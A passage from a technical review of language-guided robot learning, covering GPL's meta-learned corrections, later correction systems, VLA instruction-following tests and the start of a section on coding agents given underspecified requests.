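However, a photograph also contains details that don't matter. If it shows the red cup beside an open book, the robot has to work out whether the book is part of the goal. Somebody also has to arrange the shelf before taking the picture, which is often the job the robot was supposed to do. Liu and colleagues avoid this work by generating the image from the instruction, but this can't supply a preference that the instruction left out. For "put the cup on the shelf", the image generator has to choose a colour without any information about which cup the speaker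 meant.

A photograph of the result also doesn't show how to lift the cup or how gently to put it down. A demonstration can show both, but somebody has to be able to perform it, and the robot still has to infer which parts of the movement were deliberate. A person who carried the cup around the left side of the vase may have wanted to keep it away from a laptop, or may have just been standing on that side.

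Users can also edit the robot's plan directly, which *Distill* (2026) presents as a way to avoid accidentally leaving out critical information. An explicit plan could have a field for the cup, which would remind the user to choose one. But editing a plan takes more work than typing a sentence, and somebody has to decide in advance which choices the plan will include.

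## Can a series of corrections supply what the first instruction left out?

A person who can't describe the right place for a cup may still see that the robot has put it too far to the right. Co-Reyes and colleagues designed their 2018 method, guided policies with language (GPL), to use this kind of correction. The agent gets an instruction and attempts the task. If it fails, it gets a sentence about what to change and restarts the task.

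### How the network uses a correction

GPL is a language-conditioned policy with some extra inputs. It has three modules. The instruction module is a small neural network that turns the words of the instruction $L$ into a vector, $z_L$. The correction module looks at each earlier attempt. It compresses the trajectory $\tau_j$ into one vector and the correction $c_j$ that followed it into another, then combines the two with a further small network $f$. After $n$ attempts, it averages the results:

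$$z_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f(\tau_j, c_j).$$

The policy module takes $z_L$, $z_c$ and the current observation, and outputs a probability for each action.

The trajectory is included because many corrections make sense only in relation to a previous attempt. "Move a little left" means a different place on the shelf depending on whether the robot left the cup in the middle or at the right-hand end.

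A correction changes the agent's next attempt only by changing $z_c$, while the network's weights stay the same. So the network must already have learned, from other tasks, how a sentence about a failed attempt should change the next one. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn.

### Training on the learner's own failures

For every training task, Co-Reyes and colleagues first trained an expert policy by reinforcement learning with a known reward. They then used a version of DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations that the learner gets itself into. One round of training goes through every task as follows:

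1. The learner attempts the task with only the instruction.
2. The expert supplies the action it would have taken in each state of that attempt.
3. A program that has the details of the task generates a correction.
4. The learner tries again, with the correction and its earlier trajectory as inputs, and the expert labels the new attempt.

After each correction, the learner tries again until it solves the task or has had five corrections. The network then trains on all the labelled actions collected so far, and the next round starts with the improved learner. The corrections therefore address mistakes that the current learner makes.

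Imitation learning encourages the network to use the corrections because the expert has information that the learner lacks. Suppose the agent has to fetch a triangle from the blue room, and the instruction doesn't mention the room. The expert has learned to go there, so the correction "enter the blue room" helps the network predict the expert's actions, and using it lowers the training loss. Lian and colleagues criticised robot datasets because the words often don't help with this prediction when the scene already makes the action clear.

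### Six rooms and a hidden object

The first test takes place in a simulated building with six rooms, each behind a door of a different colour. An instruction such as "Move green triangle to green square" names an object and a destination in two different rooms, which also contain decoys. The agent sees only the seven-by-seven grid of squares around it and can't see through closed doors. At the start, it therefore doesn't know which doors to open.

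Each task has five subgoals. For this instruction, the agent might have to go into the blue room, collect the triangle, leave, go into the purple room and take the triangle to the green square. After each failed attempt, the correction is the first subgoal the agent missed. The completion rate is the share of subgoals the agent completed, not the share of tasks it solved.

With 6 object colours, 3 shapes and 6 goal colours, there are 108 possible instructions. Each leaves open which of $6 \times 5 = 30$ ordered pairs of rooms contains the object and the goal, so there are $108 \times 30 = 3{,}240$ possible tasks. If these are equally likely, an agent that has the instruction still faces $\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$ bits of uncertainty. Naming the object's room removes about 2.6 bits, and naming the goal's room removes the other 2.3.

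Two corrections could therefore supply all the missing information. An agent that used them perfectly would complete at least three of the five subgoals (0.6) after the first, "enter the blue room", and all five after the second, "enter the purple room".

Co-Reyes and colleagues trained their model on 1,700 tasks and tested it on tasks whose full list of subgoals was new. The table shows completion rates by number of corrections.

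| Version of GPL | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.066 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Without the instruction | 0.059 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Without earlier trajectories | 0.077 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| With only the latest correction | 0.067 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Directional corrections instead | not reported | 0.242 | 0.343 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
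| Yes/no corrections instead | not reported | 0.073 | 0.078 | 0.08 | 0.089 | 0.09 |

A policy trained to follow the instruction alone completed 7.5% of the subgoals, and one given all five subgoals in advance completed 73%. GPL matched the 73% after three corrections and passed it after four. Co-Reyes and colleagues conclude that their method does better with less information, because it receives only the subgoals it needs. But a correction also shows how far the last attempt got, which a list written in advance can't do, and the agent that received corrections had several attempts at the task.

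The agent that scored 0.73 had both rooms in its input, so it had the information it needed about where to go, but it still missed more than a quarter of the subgoals. The cause must have been a lack of ability, and many of GPL's corrections seem to have dealt with the same problem. In slides from 2018, Co-Reyes and colleagues show a run with the instruction "Move blue triangle to green goal". The four corrections were to enter the blue room, enter the red room, exit the blue room and pick up the blue triangle. The first two supplied the missing rooms. By the rule for choosing corrections, the agent must already have picked up the triangle and left the blue room on its second attempt, so the last two corrected failures at steps it had managed before. In another run, the agent reached the purple room, picked up a green ball and left, but after the next correction, to go to the green goal,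 it failed to pick up the ball.

The agent forgot more when the researchers kept only the latest correction. Its task completion even fell between the first correction and the second, because it undid its earlier progress.

Removing the instruction made surprisingly little difference. After five corrections, the agent scored 0.79 without it and 0.82 with it, because corrections such as "pick up the green triangle" and "go to the green goal" repeat everything the instruction contains. The corrections were meant to complete the instruction, but in this world they nearly replaced it.

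### How much is in a correction?

Tests with other kinds of correction suggest that a correction's content matters a great deal. A directional correction, such as "goal room is southwest", narrows down the rooms without naming one, and five such corrections raised the completion rate to 0.56. Yes/no corrections, such as "you are in the wrong room", hardly helped. With all three types mixed, the rate was 0.606.

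Co-Reyes and colleagues explain the score of 0.09 by noting that a yes/no correction carries little information, but this can't be the full explanation. An agent that tried a different room each time would find the object after at most five replies of "wrong room", and could then complete three subgoals. GPL apparently didn't learn to search by elimination. The expert labels probably didn't encourage it to, because an expert that has practised one task until it is near-optimal doesn't need to search.

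The slides compare scalar feedback, at 1 bit per intervention, with language, at 230 bits. The figure for language is far too high for the corrections in this test. A standard correction can name one of six rooms to enter, one of six to exit, one of 18 objects to pick up or one of six goals to go to. That makes 36 possible sentences, so each one carries at most about 5.2 bits. This was still enough to help a lot, because the first instruction left out only 4.9 bits.

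### A hidden fact

Co-Reyes and colleagues label the six-room instructions "underspecified" on their poster. The user has said that the green triangle should go on the green square, but not where in the building either one is. An agent could find both by opening doors and looking, without any further information about the user's wishes.

The baseline's score of 0.075 is weak evidence that one instruction can't be enough for this task. The baseline learned from experts that presumably went straight to the right room, so it had few examples of how to search for it. Its policy also has no memory of the current attempt beyond what it can see and what it is carrying, so it can't easily keep track of the rooms it has already checked. An agent with a memory and some practice at searching might have done much better with the same instruction.

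A person who can give the correction "enter the blue room" after the first failure could have said at the start that the triangle was in the blue room. In the other test, a longer first instruction is harder to write.

### Pushing a block to an unnamed spot

A simulated gripper has to push one of three movable blocks to a target among five fixed blocks. The instruction has the form "Move the red block close to the magenta block", where the fixed block it names is either the nearest or the second nearest to the target. The agent knows the coordinates of every block but not exactly where the user wants the movable block to go, and it can't find out by looking around because nothing in the scene marks the target.

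After each attempt, a program chooses at random among three types of correction. Some give a direction ("Move a little left"), some refer to another block ("Move left of the white block"), and some name the block to push ("Touch the red block"). The completion rate is

$$1 - \frac{\text{final distance from block to target}}{\text{initial distance}}.$$

If the block starts 10 centimetres from the target, a rate of 0.64 means that it ends 3.6 centimetres away.

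The baseline scored 0.64 with the instruction alone, and a policy that received the target's exact coordinates scored 0.96. GPL scored 0.65 before any correction, 0.80 after one, and 0.84, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90 after two, three, four and five. The first correction closed almost half of the gap to the policy with coordinates, and five closed about four-fifths of it. After ten corrections, twice the maximum it received in training, GPL scored 0.95.

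This is much better evidence for the claim about intent. Few people could give the target's coordinates, but many could say that the block was too far to the right. The corrections got the block nearly as close to the target as the coordinates did.

Not all of the improvement came from learning more about what the user wanted, however. In one example from the slides, the instruction already named the cyan block, so the first correction, "Touch cyan block", fixed a mistake in carrying out the instruction. The later corrections, "Move a lot up" and "Move a little up", did help to locate the target. Co-Reyes and colleagues don't report separate results for the three types in this world, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

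Corrections can also make things worse. In one reported failure, the agent nearly reached the target after two corrections. The next two corrections were to move near a green block, and the agent changed its path to one that the block obstructed.

The test also measured success against a precise point, even though the poster describes the human's goal in this task as imprecise. A real person who says "close to the magenta block" may be satisfied with any position close to it. For that person, some of the attempts behind the score of 0.64 would already have been successes.

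### What the five attempts leave out

Co-Reyes and colleagues compared GPL with ordinary reinforcement learning on the new tasks. A policy trained from scratch with the true reward took more than 1,000 attempts to reach the level GPL reached in five, though with enough practice it surpassed GPL. Pretraining on the other tasks sped up reinforcement learning, but it still needed more than 1,000 attempts.

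The researchers also tried replacing each correction with the total reward of the attempt. This worked poorly in the six rooms, where a low score doesn't indicate which door to try. It worked reasonably well in the block world, and they suggest that scores or simple preferences could be an alternative to language there.

The comparison with reinforcement learning counts only the attempts at new tasks. Before GPL could learn from five attempts, it needed an expert for each training task, trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm and rewards. In the six rooms, the reward was −0.01 times the distance to the next subgoal, plus 100 for completing a subgoal. In the block world, the reward was minus the sum of the gripper's distance from the block and five times the block's distance from the target. Computing either reward requires a program with access to the exact positions involved.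 The repository *Code for running "Guiding Policies with Language via Meta-Learning"* has scripts for training experts on all 3,240 room tasks and 1,000 block tasks, and its training script checks that each saved expert succeeds before meta-training begins.

If each of the 1,700 experts in the six-room world took 1,000 attempts, GPL used 1.7 million attempts in advance. It saves about 1,000 attempts on each new task, so it would need roughly 1,700 new tasks to save as many as it used, though simulated attempts are easy to run. GPL still needs a known reward function, but for the training tasks instead of the new task. This is an advantage when there are many new tasks and the reward is available only in a simulator.

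Training also needed corrections. The six-room agent went through six rounds with five corrections for each task, or 51,000 in total, and the block-pushing agent used 33,750. A program with access to the list of subgoals or the target's position wrote them all in artificial English, using a hand-designed grammar. Co-Reyes and colleagues call these sentences "fake language" and leave real language to future work. If a person took ten seconds over each correction, the 51,000 would take about 142 hours, not counting the time spent watching the attempts. A person might also give a vague or mistaken correction, or notice the second error and miss the first.

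GPL generalised to some extent. When the researchers left certain combinations of colour and shape out of training, such as green triangles, the agent completed 0.75 of the subgoals after five corrections. But it had seen other green objects and other triangles, and the sentences had the same form as in training.

The experiments show that a network can learn to use a series of corrections, and the block-pushing test shows that these corrections can supply information about a goal that the first instruction left out. The experiments can't show how often a single instruction fails to specify a real task, because the researchers deliberately wrote incomplete instructions.

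### Corrections from people to real robots

Later systems took corrections from people, and most of them did without GPL's experts.

In *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* (Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2022), the correction changes the objective of a motion planner, a program that searches for a low-cost path. A trained network turns the sentence into an extra cost, which the robot adds to its existing one. A constraint such as "go slower" stays in force, while "go to the left of the bottle" sets a temporary goal, and the arm returns to its original goal after reaching it. The planner failed in 6.4% of cases, often because an obstacle stood between the arm and its goal. One correction fixed 81% of these failures, and a second brought the total to 93%. When an obstacle was in the way, the planner already had the right goal, and the user supplied a way round the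 obstacle.

Lynch, Wahid and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Language*, point out that GPL needs paired corrections in its training data. Their own robot treats a correction as another short instruction. They recorded people pushing blocks around a table by remote control, had annotators describe short stretches of the recordings as commands, and trained a policy by imitation on almost 300,000 of these examples. The robot accepts a new command at any moment, so the user doesn't have to wait for an attempt to fail. When people guided it live towards arrangements such as a smiley face, they succeeded 85% of the time, using an average of 15 commands, compared with 25% and 6.5 commands when they had to choose all their commands in advance. The percentages are uncertain because there were only 60 attempts with live guidance, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

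These users had a definite arrangement in mind whether or not they could speak during the task, but they couldn't predict where a block would slide when the robot pushed it at a single point. No first instruction, however long, could have included that information, so users may need to make corrections even when their intent is clear.

In *No, to the Right* (Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2023), the user partly controls a robot arm with a joystick, and language determines what the joystick does. After "tilt down a little bit", for example, pushing the stick changes the angle of the gripper. In a study with 12 users, this system completed a higher share of tasks than a version without corrections or a policy that acted alone. However, some users did most of the task in correction mode, moving the arm along one axis at a time, so they had gone back to controlling the robot by hand.

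The system also interprets each correction on its own, so it can't interpret "no, the other way" or "undo that". It would presumably also fail on "the other one", which would settle which of the two cups is meant. GPL, by contrast, receives the earlier attempts and corrections as input.

*Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (Liang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) is the closest successor to GPL's idea of learning to learn. A user types instructions and feedback in a chat, and a language model responds with code for a reward function, which a planner turns into movements. The researchers trained the model on 299 successful chats with non-experts to predict how the rest of a chat would go. For each new message, the model generates eight possible continuations, picks the one that reaches success in the fewest turns, and uses the first piece of code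 from it.

On tasks that weren't in the training data, success rose from 39.4% to 66.3%. Much of this gain came before any correction, as success on the first message rose from 17.5% to 34.8%. But the model also got better at recovering from failure. Of the chats that didn't succeed at once, about 27% succeeded later with the original model and about 48% with the trained one. The people in these chats judged whether the robot had done what they wanted, so no program needed to contain the answer. Training took only 299 chats, whereas GPL took tens of thousands of corrections, probably because the language model had already been trained on ordinary text and code.

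In all of these systems, the user may have to repeat the same correction later. Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, try to prevent this with two policies. A high-level policy looks at the camera images and chooses a short command, such as "pick up the sponge", and a low-level policy carries it out with two robot arms. If the user says something else, the user's words replace the command. The system saves these words with the images and later trains the high-level policy to produce them in similar situations. This is DAgger with sentences instead of movements as the corrections, so nobody has to operate the arms to provide the new training data.

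The tasks were packing a bag, preparing trail mix and wiping a plate. Live corrections raised success rates by 15 to 50 percentage points, depending on the task and the stage. After further training on the corrections, the robot's success rates without help were 15 to 45 points above the original ones. The robot had begun to give itself commands such as "open the gripper wider" before trying again to grasp an object.

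Most of these corrections were about how to do the task, although users could also express a preference, such as wanting more M&M's in the trail mix. A correction like "move a bit to the left" is itself an instruction, so it can help only if the low-level policy follows it. Because the policy didn't always do this, the robot was far from perfect even when a person chose the commands. Shi and colleagues conclude that further progress has to come from a better low-level policy.

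## Do current robot policies respond to corrections and detailed guidance?

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, tested whether five current VLAs act on corrections written in ordinary language. After a failed episode, trying again without advice worked better than trying again with it.

### What to do and how to do it

Park and colleagues divide an instruction into a "what" part and a "how" part. The "what" part names the task, such as "put the carrot on the plate". The "how" part adds any other information that could help, such as "grasp the carrot by its green end", a path to take or a fact about the scene. Tests in which a policy reaches for the wrong object concern the "what" part.

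The same instruction about how to do a task can supply either a method or a preference. "Grasp the carrot by its green end" supplies a method if that end is easier to grip, and a preference if the speaker wants to keep the other end clean.

Accurate guidance should tell the robot something about the right action that it can't get from its observation $O_t$ and the task alone. Park and colleagues write this condition as

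$$I(A^\star_t;\, L^{\text{how}} \mid O_t, L^{\text{what}}) > 0,$$

where $A^\star_t$ is an action that accomplishes the task. Suppose an invisible barrier blocks one side of the carrot, and either side is equally likely. A true sentence about which side is open then carries 1 bit of information. A policy that uses this information should succeed more often when it gets the sentence, or at least no less often.

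### Retry, correction and reversal

The five models attempted four pick-and-place tasks in the SIMPLER simulator (also called SimplerEnv). For each failure, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro received a video and a timeline of the arm's movements, and wrote a correction of one or two sentences. Park and colleagues checked 50 of these corrections by hand. They judged that 44 identified the cause of the failure and that a robot could carry out all 50.

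They then reran every failed episode from the same starting state in three ways. The first, a retry, changed only the random seed, which determines the noise in the policy's choice of movements. The other two kept the old seed and changed the instruction. One added the correction, and the other added a reversed correction, in which Gemini had changed "right" to "left", "before closing" to "after opening", and so on.

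| Model | Failed episodes | Retry | Correction | Reversed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | 133 | 36.1% | 17.3% | 11.3% |
| InternVLA-M1 | 115 | 26.1% | 13.0% | 18.3% |
| QwenGR00T | 142 | 22.5% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| All three general models | 390 | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| InstructVLA | 210 | 11.9% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| LangForce | 84 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Both models built for instruction following | 294 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

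Every model did best with a plain retry, and none did significantly better with the correction than with its reverse. A policy that used the advice well would have done best with the correction and worst with its reverse. The two models built to follow instructions succeeded more often with the correction than with its reverse, but only in 20 episodes against 10.

The choice of seed doesn't explain why corrections did worse than the retry. The corrected runs had originally kept a seed that had already led to failure, so Park and colleagues repeated them with the retry's seed. Over all 684 failures, corrections succeeded in 10.8% of these reruns and reversed corrections in 10.5%, compared with 20.9% for the retry.

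They also tried adding a sentence that gave no advice and just asked the robot to follow the instruction as written and succeed. With the old seed, this worked in 19.7% of reruns, almost as often as a retry. So for these models, making the instruction longer was harmless on average, and the advice about movement caused the harm.

The robot received each correction before it started, even when the correction concerned a later moment. But in nearly half of the failures, the robot first went wrong at the first step, and corrections helped less than retries in those cases too.

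### Guidance during the episode

Park and colleagues also tested guidance given while the robot was working. Every eight steps, a second model (Qwen3-VL-8B) processed the camera images. In one mode it wrote a correction only when it detected a failure, and in the other it always described the next movement. The robot had 240 steps per episode, four times the usual number, to give the guidance time to take effect.

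Occasional corrections made little difference, lowering success by 1.2 percentage points for the general models and 1.3 for the two models built for instruction following. Constant guidance lowered success much more, from 69.4% to 56.5% for the general models (12.9 points) and from 62.8% to 45.8% for the instruction-following models (17.0 points).

Some of this guidance was probably wrong, since the model that wrote it had to judge the situation from pictures. Park and colleagues acknowledge that wrong guidance may account for part of the loss in performance. But the same model's guidance did much less harm after they changed how the robot policies were trained.

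### A sentence for each part of the movement

In BridgeData V2, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, each episode has a single instruction. For example, the instruction stays the same while the arm approaches a spoon, closes its gripper and carries the spoon to a tray. Park and colleagues suspect that a policy trained this way uses the instruction mainly to identify the task and never learns how an instruction about movement should change the arm's movement.

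They first checked whether the policies gave the corrections too little attention. Per token, a correction received between 0.41 and 1.03 times as much attention as the task instruction. LangForce had the highest ratio and still didn't clearly benefit from corrections, so a lack of attention can't be the whole problem.

Park and colleagues tested their explanation by adding more language to the same demonstrations. An earlier project had labelled each moment of these recordings with a subtask and a simple motion. They divided each episode where the subtask changed, and a language model wrote one sentence for each segment. For one segment of the spoon task, the instruction was to go down to the spoon, stop at the right height for grasping and close the gripper. This produced 272,662 sentences for 43,771 episodes. The team trained all five models on these sentences and the task instructions,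 and a control version of each on the task instructions alone.

They measured the effect by comparing the arm's path under a correction with its path under the reversed one. When told to move right, the gripper should on average have been further right than when told to move left. This was true in 84.4% of episodes for the models trained on segment sentences, but only 52.7% for the controls and 53.5% for the original models, which is close to the chance level of about 50%. The typical difference between the two paths was also larger, at 1.74 centimetres for the models trained on segment sentences and 0.15 for the controls. The demonstrations were identical, so the added language must have caused the change. The measure covers only left, right, up and down.

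Task success improved less clearly. The table gives success rates over all failed episodes.

| Training | Retry | Correction | Reversed correction | Sentence without advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions only (control) | 13.1% | 5.9% | 3.8% | 6.3% |
| With segment sentences | 14.4% | 12.1% | 9.6% | 11.8% |

The policies recovered twice as many episodes with corrections as before, but recoveries with reversed corrections and with the sentence without advice rose by similar amounts. If the policies had simply learned to follow corrections more closely, reversed corrections should have done more harm than before. Most of the gain therefore probably came from the policies adapting to longer instructions. Only InternVLA-M1 recovered more episodes with a correction than with a retry, and that difference was not significant.

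Constant guidance then reduced performance by only 2.0 points on average instead of 13.1, and three of the five models did slightly better with it than without it.

Park and colleagues suggest that success improved so little because these tasks depend heavily on the scene and on luck. Another possible reason is that "further to the right" doesn't give a distance. An arm that missed the spoon by one centimetre could follow the correction, move three centimetres further, and miss again.

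### When success depends on the guidance

Park and colleagues built SIMPLER-IN, a benchmark with three tasks in which only the instruction provides a necessary detail. In Path, a transparent barrier blocks one side of a carrot, and the instruction states which side is open. In Grasp, the instruction specifies whether to grasp the green or orange end of the carrot. In Place, it specifies whether to put a spoon on the near or far half of a towel. Path therefore tests whether a policy can use a fact that the camera doesn't show, while the instructions in Grasp and Place could equally express someone's preference.

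Each cell below gives the share of episodes in which the robot completed the basic task, then the share of those successes in which it also followed the guidance. In Grasp and Place, a policy that ignores the guidance should still match it by chance about half the time.

| Models | Path | Grasp | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.2%, 0% | 55.0%, 54.5% | 50.8%, 52.5% |
| Control | 8.3%, 0% | 50.0%, 46.7% | 23.3%, 46.4% |
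| With segment sentences | 20.8%, 0% | 42.5%, 35.3% | 37.5%, 44.4% |

In all 52 successful Path episodes, the gripper passed over the barrier. This test is hard because the robot has to approach and leave by an unusual route to avoid an obstacle it can't see. The Grasp and Place results are more informative because the robot could see both ends of the carrot and both halves of the towel, yet the models still did no better than chance.

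The policies seem to have learned to follow only the kind of guidance that the segment sentences contained. They learned to respond to "left" and "down" but not to "by the green end". Of the segment sentences, 83.5% mentioned a direction of motion, but very few mentioned a part of an object or a side from which to approach it.

All these experiments used one simulated arm and short tasks, and the retraining updated only part of most networks. Retraining on a larger collection with more varied sentences might work better.

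### Naming the next task

Language helps more when it names something the policy has already learned to do. In *CoachSI*, robots had to complete household tasks with several parts, such as putting a croissant in a pan and then turning on the stove. The policies could often do each part when asked separately, but tended to stall in the full task.

The coach is a vision-language model that was not trained for coaching. It receives the camera images and replaces the task instruction with the next item from a prepared list, such as "Turn on the front right burner of the stove." Each item has the same form as the short instructions used to train the policy.

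*CoachSI* tested whether naming the next step helps a stalled robot, using 500 stalled states from two policies. With the original instruction, the robot completed its next subgoal in about 3% of continuations. When a program with access to the simulator named the correct next step, the rate rose by 10.5 percentage points, a 4.6-fold increase. The coach, using only camera images, achieved 91% of this program's gain on the states where both were tested. In a smaller test, paraphrasing the original instruction made little difference and naming the wrong step lowered task success, so the policies were evidently using the content of the instruction. However, most continuations still failed to complete the subgoal when the correct step was named, so *CoachSI*'s claim that the policies lacked only the next step is too strong.

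Keeping the coach on for whole episodes lowered success from 47.4% to 41.9%. With the coach on, the robot completed 28.7% of the episodes that the policy had failed alone, which would have added about 15 points if nothing else had changed. It must therefore have failed more than two-fifths of the episodes that the policy had completed alone, although rerunning the policy without the coach would also have failed some of those. The drop agrees with Park and colleagues' finding that constant guidance does harm.

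The coach was more useful for producing training data. *CoachSI* kept only the coached episodes that succeeded, replaced the coach's sentences with the original task instruction, and trained one of the policies on them. That policy's success rate without a coach rose from 47.4% to 59.3%, or to 56.8% if the coach had worked from images alone. The same amount of extra data from human demonstrations raised it to only 49.4%, and data from the policy's own successes raised it to 51.9%. The robot had learned to continue without the coach, so the improvement doesn't mean it had become better at following detailed guidance.

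Hi Robot, a 2025 system, also has two levels but keeps using the upper one. Park and colleagues describe such systems as having a language or vision-language model that plans the task and a lower policy that executes a restricted set of commands learned in training. *Yell At Your Robot*, where live corrections did help, had a similar arrangement. Park and colleagues copied the two levels to test constant guidance, but their lower policies had not been trained on such commands, so their negative result is weak evidence about Hi Robot itself.

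### Searching for words that work

A frozen policy, one whose weights no longer change, may respond well to one phrasing and badly to another with the same meaning. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) trained a small language model to find useful phrasings for $\pi_{0.5}$.

A vision-language model first described videos of the robot at work, and the language model learned to produce similar descriptions from the camera image. Another model wrote 16 variations of each sequence of sentences. The researchers tried these on the robot and estimated the improvement,

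$$\Delta = \text{success with the new words} - \text{success with the original instruction}.$$

They trained the language model further on the sequences that helped most. At run time, the model chooses new words as the scene changes. In one demonstration, a person took a green cube out of the correct bin, and the system told the policy to put the cube back in the blue bin.

Because new words can also make things worse, a separate predictor estimates $\Delta$ before each episode, and the system intervenes only if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Jeong and colleagues collected cases in which new words had done harm and set the threshold so that about 90% of those cases fell below it. In simulation, this reduced how often the system intervened when doing so would hurt, from 38.9% to 9.3% of such cases. The system kept the original instruction in 57.7% of episodes.

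In environments seen during training, Jeong and colleagues report improvements of 24.7% in simulation and 65.0% on a real robot. They also applied the method to another VLA, MolmoAct2. Its success rate rose from 32.5% to 40.6% in simulation, and from 40.0% to 76.7% over 30 trials of sorting cubes on a real robot.

These gains show that better wording can improve a robot's performance without changing its policy. But the researchers had to find that wording by trial and error because they couldn't predict what would work. A person typing a correction can't predict it either, and has no chance to try 16 versions first.

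### Turning a sentence into a movement

Another solution is not to give the correction to the policy at all. In Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, a person watches a failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts each clause into a direction, a size and a time window. The system then adds the resulting push to the frozen policy's actions:

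$$a_t^{\text{corrected}} = a_t + \delta_t.$$

The push $\delta_t$ rises from zero and falls back to zero within the window, and the policy acts alone for the rest of the episode. "More" means between 50% and 80% of the largest step the controller allows. The policy is not trained and never receives the sentence.

To find out which failures this could fix, one annotator sorted the failures of OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$ on unfamiliar instructions into four kinds. In about half of the failing instructions, the policy misunderstood a spatial reference, such as "the middle bowl". In 22% to 25%, it took the wrong object, and in 5% to 7%, it abandoned the task after the first part. In the remaining 22% to 23%, it reached for the right target but misjudged how far or how hard to move. A push can help with that last kind, but it can't indicate "the other bowl", so it couldn't resolve which of two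 cups the speaker meant.

In simulation, the method recovered 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones. Some of these recoveries may be luck, because Kwon and colleagues didn't compare the method with a plain retry. In Park and colleagues' tests, a plain retry recovered more than a third of $\pi_0$'s failures. Kwon and colleagues also applied corrections only after failures in these tests. When they applied one to all 50 episodes of a microwave task, it fixed 5 of the 9 failures but turned 8 of the 41 successes into failures.

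The real-robot results are stronger because the correction applied to every trial. After the researchers moved the robot's base, its success at picking up and placing familiar objects fell to 10 of 30 trials in each of two conditions. With corrections, it succeeded in all 30 trials in both conditions. With a new object, it succeeded in 2 of 30 trials without corrections and 24 of 30 with them. It failed every trial of folding a shirt and stacking boxes, with or without a correction.

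Kwon and colleagues wrote the corrections themselves. When a language model wrote them from the same videos, its corrections recovered no failures in up to ten attempts. The researchers attribute the difference to a person's sense of how large the error was and when it occurred, details that are also missing from a correction that says only "further to the right".

### Rewriting the robot's program

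A coding agent can act on a correction by changing the program that controls the robot. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a language model (Claude Opus 4.6) writes a program that calls ready-made tools for detecting objects, choosing grasps and planning movements. If the robot fails, a person might type "grasp the cup from the top". The agent uses this correction and a record of the program's execution to revise the code, without training a new network, and stores the lesson for later tasks.

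After at most five rounds of expert corrections, this system succeeded in 81% of trials on average across eight real-robot tasks, with ten trials per task. When a vision-language model wrote the corrections instead, the average was 38%. The VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ averaged 36%, but it received no corrections, so the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. $\pi_{0.5}$ did better than the corrected programs on two simple pick-and-place tasks.

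Chen and colleagues also had six people teach the robot to place a cup upright on a table and then a box upright on a shelf. Lessons from the first task reduced the average number of requests for help on the second from 4.67 to 0.83. The robot completed the second task without further help for four of the six people with these lessons, and for none without them.

Lessons drawn from more people's corrections can cover more tasks. In *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills*, Christie, Dai and colleagues (2026) collected 224 corrections from 20 people on 20 simulated tasks. A language model merged similar corrections and discarded those that conflicted with code that had worked. On five new tasks, a robot using this collection succeeded in 78% of simulated trials, compared with 42% when the corrections were stored without merging. A real robot succeeded in 88% of trials, but people could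 correct it during these trials and did so about 1.5 times per attempt.

Corrections can also change what the robot tries to optimise. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) gives the example "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model adds distance from the laptop to the features in the robot's reward, extends this to other electronics, and removes features that don't matter. Demonstrations then determine how much each feature counts. In a simulated study, 12 people rated this system higher for understanding their intent than one that could only add features and one that could only remove them. However, the researchers had assigned the participants' preferences, and the method does not distinguish "stay away" from "stay even further away".

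### Fixed commands and free wording

The results differ largely because the part that has to interpret the sentence varies from system to system. Park and colleagues gave freely worded sentences directly to policies trained on whole-task instructions. The coach in *CoachSI* uses only sentences in a form that the policy can already follow, and Jeong and colleagues keep only wording that has worked in trials. In the systems that adjust movements or rewrite programs, a general language model interprets the correction, and the part that moves the arm receives numbers or code.

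Retraining can help a policy respond to a wider range of sentences, but in Park and colleagues' experiment the range grew only to include the kinds of guidance in the new data. A frozen policy is more limited, because new instructions can only bring out behaviour it has already learned.

Suppose the robot has picked up the red cup, and the user says, "No, the other one, and hold it by the rim." A vision-language model could translate the first part into an ordinary task instruction, "put the blue cup on the shelf". The policy may still take the red cup if it learned to ignore the colour in that scene. The second part is unlike any instruction the policy was trained on, unless the demonstrations included sentences about where to hold a cup. A program with a tool for choosing grasps could act on it if the tool can find the rim.

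## What do software agents do when a request leaves something out?

A language model that runs commands on a server may understand every word of "delete the old branch" and still delete the wrong one if the project has three old branches.

In a software agent, the language model is the policy and proposes a command. A surrounding program, called the harness, runs the command and returns the output, and the model then chooses its next step. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode are harnesses for programming. The model can write a question to the user instead of a command. The outcome of an incomplete request therefore depends on whether the agent detects the gap and whether it then asks or guesses.

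### One task, stated fully and vaguely

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderspecBench, a benchmark built from 69 kinds of task in software maintenance and server administration. Each is based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or a tool's documentation. The benchmark varies how clearly the instruction states the intended action (four levels), how clearly it identifies the target (four levels) and how much damage a mistake could do (two levels). This gives 32 versions of each task, or 2,208 prompts in total. The files, the tools and the one correct action are the same in all 32 versions of a task.

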